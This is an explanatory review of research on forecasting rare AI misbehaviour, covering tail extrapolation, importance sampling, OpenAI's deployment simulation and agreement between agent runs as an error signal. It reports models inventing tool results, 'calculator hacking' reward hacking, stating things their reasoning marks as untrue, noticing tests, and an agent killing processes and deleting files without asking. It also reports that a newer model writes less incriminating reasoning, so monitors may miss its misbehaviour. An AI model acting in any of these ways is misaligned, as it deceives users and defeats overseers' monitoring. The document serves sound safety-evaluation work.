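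Even when test and real prompts come from the same population, a small test can miss a kind of prompt entirely. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into random noise, curvature in the tail and the effect of kinds of prompt missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million is of some dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores will then come from other kinds of prompt, and the forecast based on them will be too low.

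They tested this on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and defined the risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had mostly overestimated the risk, but their prompts for each question came from a single generator and were probably much more alike than real ones, so the WildChat result is the better guide to what happens with a mixed group of users.

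Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on a simple agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. They deliberately caused the forecast to fail by making layouts with many traps so rare that a test of 96 layouts usually contained none, while a set of 1,920 nearly always contained at least one. They then trained the agent to make its worst results easier to forecast, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

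Noise and curvature are still a problem even when the sample includes every kind of prompt. A slope fitted to ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value or more, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the worked example, changing the rise in the score per tenfold step by a third would move the 1-in-100,000 forecast from 0.13 to 0.07 or 0.21.

Curvature is even harder to detect. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the shape of the tail of toxicity scores before and after adding noise to a model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fitted curves passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only a thirtieth as large. The smaller analysis used the top 100 scores, whereas Jones and colleagues fit their line to only ten, so a good fit is weak evidence that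 their line will stay straight.

### Measuring small probabilities

The method needs the elicitation probability of each prompt, and these probabilities are often tiny. Jones and colleagues usually chose a target sentence in advance and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens instead of sampling. This takes little compute and works for very small probabilities, but it misses every other wording of the same answer.

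Sampling counts the behaviour however it is worded, but it needs many more outputs. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of exactly 0.1%, and an evaluator samples each one 100 times. About 95 prompts will show the behaviour at least once, and about five of those will show it twice. The ten highest estimates will be 1% or 2%, and a line fitted to them would wrongly forecast that some prompts are much more likely to elicit the behaviour. The evaluator can avoid this error by sampling the top prompts again and using only the new results.

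Adding more prompts doesn't make up for too few runs of each. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) used data from maths and coding problems that open models had attempted 10,000 times each.

With only 16 runs per problem, an evaluator may be unable to estimate closely the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. In calculations for different models and sets of problems, the highest possible share was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, even with an unlimited number of problems.

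An evaluator can narrow that range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and allocate more of the runs to the hardest problems. Their predictions were more accurate than those from straight-line fits. But Singh and Singh found that, on one set of school maths problems, a forecast of this type could understate the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

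Most of the follow-up work since 2025 tries to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of output $x_i$ under the original and altered models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful output that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as one thousandth of a harmful output. With this correction, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling.

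Forecasts of rare behaviour are needed because testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear over many samples. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 samples of each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. This test was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and the random split put versions of the same requests in both.

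Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's next-token scores with those of a less safe version. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at settings where compliance is common, then extend the trend back to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this matched plain sampling with up to 30 times as many runs at separating requests that sometimes succeed from those that never did in 100,000 tries. The estimated rates could still be too high or too low, since this result concerns only how well the method separates requests. A commenter on their post pointed out that the less safe version may fail in different ways from the original, in which case the trend would track the wrong failures.

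These methods need access to a model's weights or token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only its answers. They start with random prompts, keep the tenth or so that produce the most severe answers, search for similar prompts whose answers are at least as severe, and repeat. Keeping a tenth in each of three rounds reaches the 1-in-1,000 level. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. However, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

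### Why long agent runs cost so much more

An evaluator needs 10,000 runs of one prompt to see a 1-in-1,000 behaviour about ten times, and ten million runs to do the same for 1,000 prompts. Bjarnason and colleagues made 60,000 runs in their whole study of coding agents. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten, which would help, but the evaluator would still need many complete runs of the most dangerous prompts.

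The shortcut of choosing a target sentence doesn't work for agents, because an agent can delete a database through countless sequences of commands. Near misses are also hard to score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record of whether the data survived doesn't show how close a harmless run came to deleting it.

Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer, because the correction for a whole run is the product of the corrections for its tokens. If the altered model makes each token of a harmful 1,000-token run 1% more likely, the whole run becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Small differences between runs can therefore produce large differences in weight, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

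Yang and colleagues try to keep the weights stable by retraining the altered model and limiting how far it moves from the original. For some events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They tested it on GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters, both producing text without tools. Angell and colleagues likewise tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

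## Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare behaviour against more prompts from the same generator. OpenAI has compared forecasts with how its models behaved after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method, which they call deployment simulation.

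### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method starts from conversations that users had with an earlier model, and it has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had recorded before.
4. The researchers fix a list of misbehaviours and a grading prompt for each, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
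5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The method covers many conversations but generates only one new reply in each. Like a single run of each benchmark task, this can't show whether the model always fails in a few conversations or occasionally fails in all of them.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data and leaves out business accounts, file attachments and coding agents. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so the four releases allow three forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

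They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, extremism and help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results, but one is the model writing in its reasoning that it is being tested.

The same graders, based on GPT-5 Thinking, supplied both the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison tests how well the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. If a grader missed half of all cases both in the simulation and after release, the forecast would look just as accurate.

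### Rises and falls

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts taken from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of those cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7.

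This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. The simulation got all three right, but its rates were only about 1 or 2 per 100,000 replies. With about 200,000 replies per simulation, each of those predictions depended on a difference of one or two flagged replies. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times.

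A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot. The simulation gave the right direction of change in 20 of the 27 cases, and the difficult prompts gave it in 16. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, which is little better than guessing.

### Forecast rates and real rates

Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

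Anyone who knows which behaviours are common can get a high correlation, because some are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that every behaviour would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, compared with 13 of the GPT-5.2 rates.

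The table gives nine of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. It includes all five that were off by more than a factor of two.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
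| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming first-hand experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Stating facts its reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where it correctly forecast that a common form of deception would triple. But all five large misses were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

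The researchers had registered a formal test in advance. If K of N real replies show a behaviour, a forecast rate p gets the score

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is the real rate, K/N. On average across the 20 behaviours, the simulation scored slightly worse than assuming that rates would not change. To test whether the simulation was better, the researchers flipped the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result (p = 0.66), so the test provides no evidence that simulation is better.

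The score gives most weight to common behaviours. When a behaviour is rare and its real rate is q, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

$$q\left(\log\frac{q}{p} - 1 + \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

An error of a given factor therefore counts 100 times as much for a behaviour that occurs 200 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs twice. In the GPT-5.4 results, the simulation's large lead on tool results and its large shortfall on untrue facts nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for almost 90% of the remaining deficit. Even a good forecast of extremism would hardly have changed the result, although a developer may care more about extremism.

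The researchers point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Much of this follows from how they divided the cases, because using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, which must be badly wrong where the change was large and nearly right where it was small.

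### When the researchers made the forecasts

The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but finished them after the release. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, just before the model came out. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. The table gives the p-values for each version, where a small value is evidence that the simulation was better.

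| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation's forecasts were never clearly better than assuming that rates would stay the same. Their advantage over forecasts based on the difficult prompts looked strong in April but became marginal after the corrections, and the researchers say the final figure should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release were not clearly better than either alternative.

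### Calculator hacking

The largest miss concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn good grades in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The researchers found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed the habit before release, even though it was absent from the GPT-5 conversations they replayed. This is the best evidence that the method can find problems nobody is looking for. But it is a single case involving a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about the problem when they ran the audit.

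For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall by 85%. The rate tripled instead, to 21 times the forecast. Chance in sampling can't explain the gap, because at the real rate, 200,000 simulated replies would have contained about 70 cases, and the forecast implies they contained about three.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that new misbehaviour occurring at least once in 35,000 conversations is therefore unlikely, assuming the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

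OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For these, a developer would have to extrapolate from the worst prompts or search for failures deliberately.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users sent the new model different messages, or because the simulation did not reproduce the real service. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate of a behaviour when GPT-5.4 replies to conversations from GPT-5.2, and let r(5.4) be its rate in real use. Then

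$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, because the model and the simulation stay the same. The second measures the mismatch between the simulation and the real service, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

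The mismatch between the simulation and the live service caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a fault they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

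Changes in users' messages could matter more when a release gives the model new abilities, because it could attract quite different requests. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product, and the researchers warn that their results are not evidence about releases that bring larger changes.

For many behaviours, the real weekly rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the variation isn't all due to users. The researchers conclude that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations. They measured GPT-5.4's behaviour over just two weeks, starting a week after release, so its measured rates might also have been different in another period.

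### Whether the model recognised the simulation

The researchers tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell simulated conversations from real ones. They gave it complete conversations from its own use, from simulations and from six groups of traditional tests, and asked whether each was an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

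The first two figures are similar partly because each simulated conversation is a real one with a new final reply. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about tests while working, so the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was doing so unprompted.

| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
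| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The zeros in the second row come from tests of ability, so there was no alignment test to notice. The figure was 27% in tests of whether a model would scheme against its developers.

The simulated rates in the last two rows are lower than the real ones by more than chance would explain, given that each group had more than 200,000 conversations. The simulation therefore differed slightly from real use, but it was much closer than the traditional tests were. None of these measures would detect a model that behaved differently without writing down why.

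### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chats. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. When the new model issued a command, the simulator made up a plausible response. It could look at the original session and reuse a result if the new model made the same call. It could also run some commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, consult a database of past tool calls and their results, and use read-only access to network services.

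The test of realism gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were impossible to tell apart, the judge would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it.

That score doesn't establish that the simulation gets the rate of misbehaviour right. Suppose a simulation were perfect except that it left out the one session in 10,000 in which the real agent does something severe. Even an ideal judge could only guess on the other 9,999, so the simulated endings would still win 49.995% of the time. The realism score would look perfect, but the forecast rate of severe behaviour would be zero. The judge may also overlook differences that a better one would notice. A low score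 may reflect details, such as an odd timestamp, that have no effect on how the agent behaves.

Comparing the rates themselves is more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour agreed with the real ones, but OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars. This was an easy version of the test, because a model repeating its own work will often make the same tool calls as before, and the simulator can copy the earlier results. When a new model approaches the job differently, the simulator has to invent more of the results.

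### Later releases

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5, used as a coding agent, would show several kinds of misbehaviour slightly more often than GPT-5.4, almost always in minor forms. Misbehaviour at the second-highest of five severity levels occurred in 0.01% of simulated sessions for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

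Those figures depend on a monitor that reads each session and grades its severity. When run repeatedly on 21 real sessions that staff had placed at the second-highest level, it gave that grade or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline sessions, it did so 69% of the time. This inconsistency on borderline sessions adds uncertainty to a rate as low as 0.01%.

There has been no fair check of the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says the simulation had changed too much since April for the old forecasts to be comparable with the real rates. Its section on coding agents gives no comparison for GPT-5.5 either. A developer that keeps improving its measurements can repeatedly lose the chance to test its forecasts unless it also continues to run the old version of those measurements.

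For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. If the simulation halves the apparent rate of a behaviour for both models, the error cancels and the relative change is still right. GPT-5.4's results suggest the benefit is small. Across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, multiplying the previous model's real rate by the simulated change would have reduced the average error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The correction fails if the simulation distorts the two models' rates by different factors.

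The simulation seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own ChatGPT conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI considers the harmful-content error mostly consistent with chance but says that several of the misaligned-behaviour errors are not.

OpenAI has partly checked the forecast for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, it found increases of similar size. In one case, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it killed processes and removed working files on three others without asking.

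This is the most direct evidence that simulated tools can forecast how an agent will behave in use, but it has several weaknesses. OpenAI gives no figures for the increase it observed. Some of the replayed sessions came from OpenAI employees using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast already drew on how people used the new model. OpenAI also points out that its employees are not typical customers. The realism score was lower than before, at 42%. *Lost in Simulation* compared a customer-service agent's results with simulated users to its results with human users, but the humans were recruits acting out set tasks.

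OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the monitor that raised the flags relied on that reasoning, as it did for Sol, some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect.

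### Using public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat these tests because they don't have the conversations. OpenAI's team therefore also tried the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts from public data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The public-data forecasts also identified the better of two models on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Public data is therefore useful for spotting large problems but too unreliable for choosing between similar models.

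*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two more models, o3 and GPT-5. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replies at close to its real rate, although the WildChat conversations predate the model by more than a year.

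An outside auditor usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for presenting uncertain information as certain, which is hard for a grader to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Public data gave the least accurate forecasts for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 across all misaligned behaviours, and it may come from using unadjusted rates, which produce very large ratios when one dataset contains almost no cases. It is still plausible that public data does worse on these behaviours, because about two thirds of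 the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and chats that short contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents do.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that appear in both, their ranking was nearly identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. But both tests could be wrong about real use in the same way. Checking the ranking against real use would require each developer to measure the same behaviours in its users' private conversations.

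## Disagreement between runs as a sign of error

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model will go wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. One easy way to check an answer is to run the agent again. If a question has one correct answer and three runs give three different answers, at least two of them are wrong. If all three runs give the same answer, it may be right, or they may all have made the same mistake.

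### Ten runs of 200 questions

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested this on four models with 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agents could search for an article, open it and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta then counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs.

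| Model | Accuracy with 1 or 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | AUROC for spotting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

All four models were much more accurate on questions where their runs followed similar paths. The AUROC figures (0.5 is chance) are a little inflated, because Mehta tried several measures of disagreement and reports the best one for each model.

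An AUROC of about 0.7 still means many false alarms. For GPT-5, the best rule flagged questions on which the ten answers were widely spread. It caught 56% of the wrong answers, but nearly two thirds of the answers it flagged were right. Human reviewers who checked every flagged answer would spend most of their time confirming correct work.

### Controlling for difficulty

Hard questions might cause both the disagreement and the errors. To check, Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models and compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easiest questions, Gemini (by 16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8) were still more accurate on those with few action sequences, but Claude was 0.5 points less accurate.

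A partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after allowing for a third, supports the same conclusion. After allowing for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Difficulty therefore explains much of the original gap. The adjustment may remove too much, because a model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure.

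Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect. Claude was both consistent and right on 68% of the questions, which left little variation for disagreement to explain. Claude's mistakes were also often consistent, so many of them could not be detected from disagreement between runs. When its majority answer was wrong, the ten runs had followed only one or two paths in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for Llama.

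Some of these consistent mistakes were really grading errors. On the 36 hardest questions, the models were consistent in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of those wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers written differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

Controlling for difficulty matters less to someone who only wants to find errors. If hard questions cause disagreement, disagreement still shows which answers to check. A user also can't look up a question's difficulty in advance, since measuring it took 40 runs and an answer key.

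### Withholding answers works better than voting

With three runs, the system can either return the most common answer or respond only when all three agree. The table gives Mehta's results for both.

| Model | One run | Most common of three | When all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
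| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Requiring agreement raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only on the questions they still answered. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Llama gets about 74 right and 26 wrong. With the agreement rule, it gets 47 right and 7 wrong and leaves 46 unanswered. For about 29 of those 46, the most common answer would have been right. The rule suits jobs where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

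Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly with probability p, and its wrong runs all give the same wrong answer. The majority of three runs is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If a single run has a 70% chance of being correct, a majority vote over three independent runs raises that chance to 78%, but it lowers a 30% chance to 22%. Voting would therefore not raise the average score on a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

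*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured these losses for two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote among 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. It lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for the first model and 66% for the second, but the averages still rose because a few large gains outweighed the many small losses.

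Withholding an answer when runs disagree works even if every run is wrong, as long as the wrong runs differ from one another. Mehta suggests that agents gain less from voting than chatbots do because an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, steers the rest of the run.

Withholding answers when runs disagree cannot remove every error, because agents get some questions consistently wrong. Questions answered wrongly with at most two action sequences across runs made up 5.5% to 10% of the total. Requiring five runs to agree instead of three raised accuracy on the answered questions by only 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, and left another 6 to 10 questions in every 100 unanswered.

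Gemini's results show that it matters which parts of the runs are compared. Disagreement among action sequences signalled error better for Gemini than for any other model, but agreement among its answers was nearly useless as a signal. Its most common answer was right 73% of the time when all three runs agreed and about 70% of the time when they didn't, apparently because Gemini reached the same wrong answer through different action sequences. If it had answered only the questions that produced one or two distinct action sequences, it would have answered 61% of them with 86.5% accuracy, though that rule requires ten runs.

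### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

The evidence is less encouraging on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers by each asking every assigned question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The models, which came out in 2025 and do not reason at length before answering, gave single answers without using tools.

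Ding used the agreement score, the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. Across twelve comparisons, the rank correlation between this score and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and was weak in most.

Disagreement between runs was weakest as a sign of error for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on the science questions. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. Keeping only these cases would have lowered the error rate only slightly, since the most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the science questions. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but at least as accurate. It reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those.

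Bahuguna found something similar in the two small models. On the questions where each model agreed with itself most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. The second model's most common answer was right more often on the questions where that model agreed with itself least.

Part of this agreement came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. The models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal a preference for a position, because the options never move, but reordering them can.

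Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with 48 of the science questions and ten answers to each.

| Model | Wrong when at least 80% agreed | Correlation of agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 0.44 |

Opus was again the most consistent model but not the most accurate, although the accuracy gap was only about two questions. Its overall accuracy, 58%, is also far below what leading models normally score on GPQA Diamond, so these figures may not reflect how Opus performs in ordinary use. The check gives some reason to think the problem extends beyond GPT-4.1, but it is too small to show how large the problem is in current models.

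Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered the same 14 shared questions incorrectly, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would have produced about five such matches, given how often each model picked each letter. The companies may have trained the models on similar text with similar misconceptions, and some questions may have faulty answer keys.

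### Ranking, withholding and correcting

An error signal can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong without helping anyone correct them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates ranking answers, withholding some of them and correcting them. Suppose a system replaces an answer whenever its runs disagree too much. Its accuracy then changes by exactly

$$\Delta = P(\text{replaced, wrong before, right after}) - P(\text{replaced, right before, wrong after})$$

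The change in accuracy is the share of answers the system corrects minus the share it changes from right to wrong. The formula does not include AUROC. A signal could identify every wrong answer, but if each replacement is also wrong, accuracy stays the same and the extra runs are wasted.

Sethi tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 30 tasks in a simulated house, such as finding an object and putting it in the fridge. At each step, a checking program queried the model again with three rewordings of the prompt. If fewer than half of the new answers matched the original action, the program replaced that action with a new sample. The average agreement over a task ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.99. But the model succeeded on the same 11 tasks with or without the checks, which raised the number of model calls per task from about 6 to 27.

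Sethi did not record how often the program replaced an action in this experiment, so it is unclear why the checks failed to help. The program may have replaced very few actions, or the replacements may have been no better than the originals.

A second experiment used a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 school maths problems. The model got only four wrong on the first attempt, so even a perfect correction method could have fixed only four answers. If a method has no real effect, each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so four gains and no losses would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six gains, so no method could have passed the test by correcting these errors. The checking programs replaced none of the 60 answers. As models improve, experiments on correcting their errors will need harder problems or many more of them.

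### Agreement at each step

An agent can also check for disagreement before each action instead of waiting for the final answer. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) describes a method called TrACE, which samples two candidate actions and proceeds if they match. If they don't, it keeps sampling until at least 75% agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight samples, then takes the most common action.

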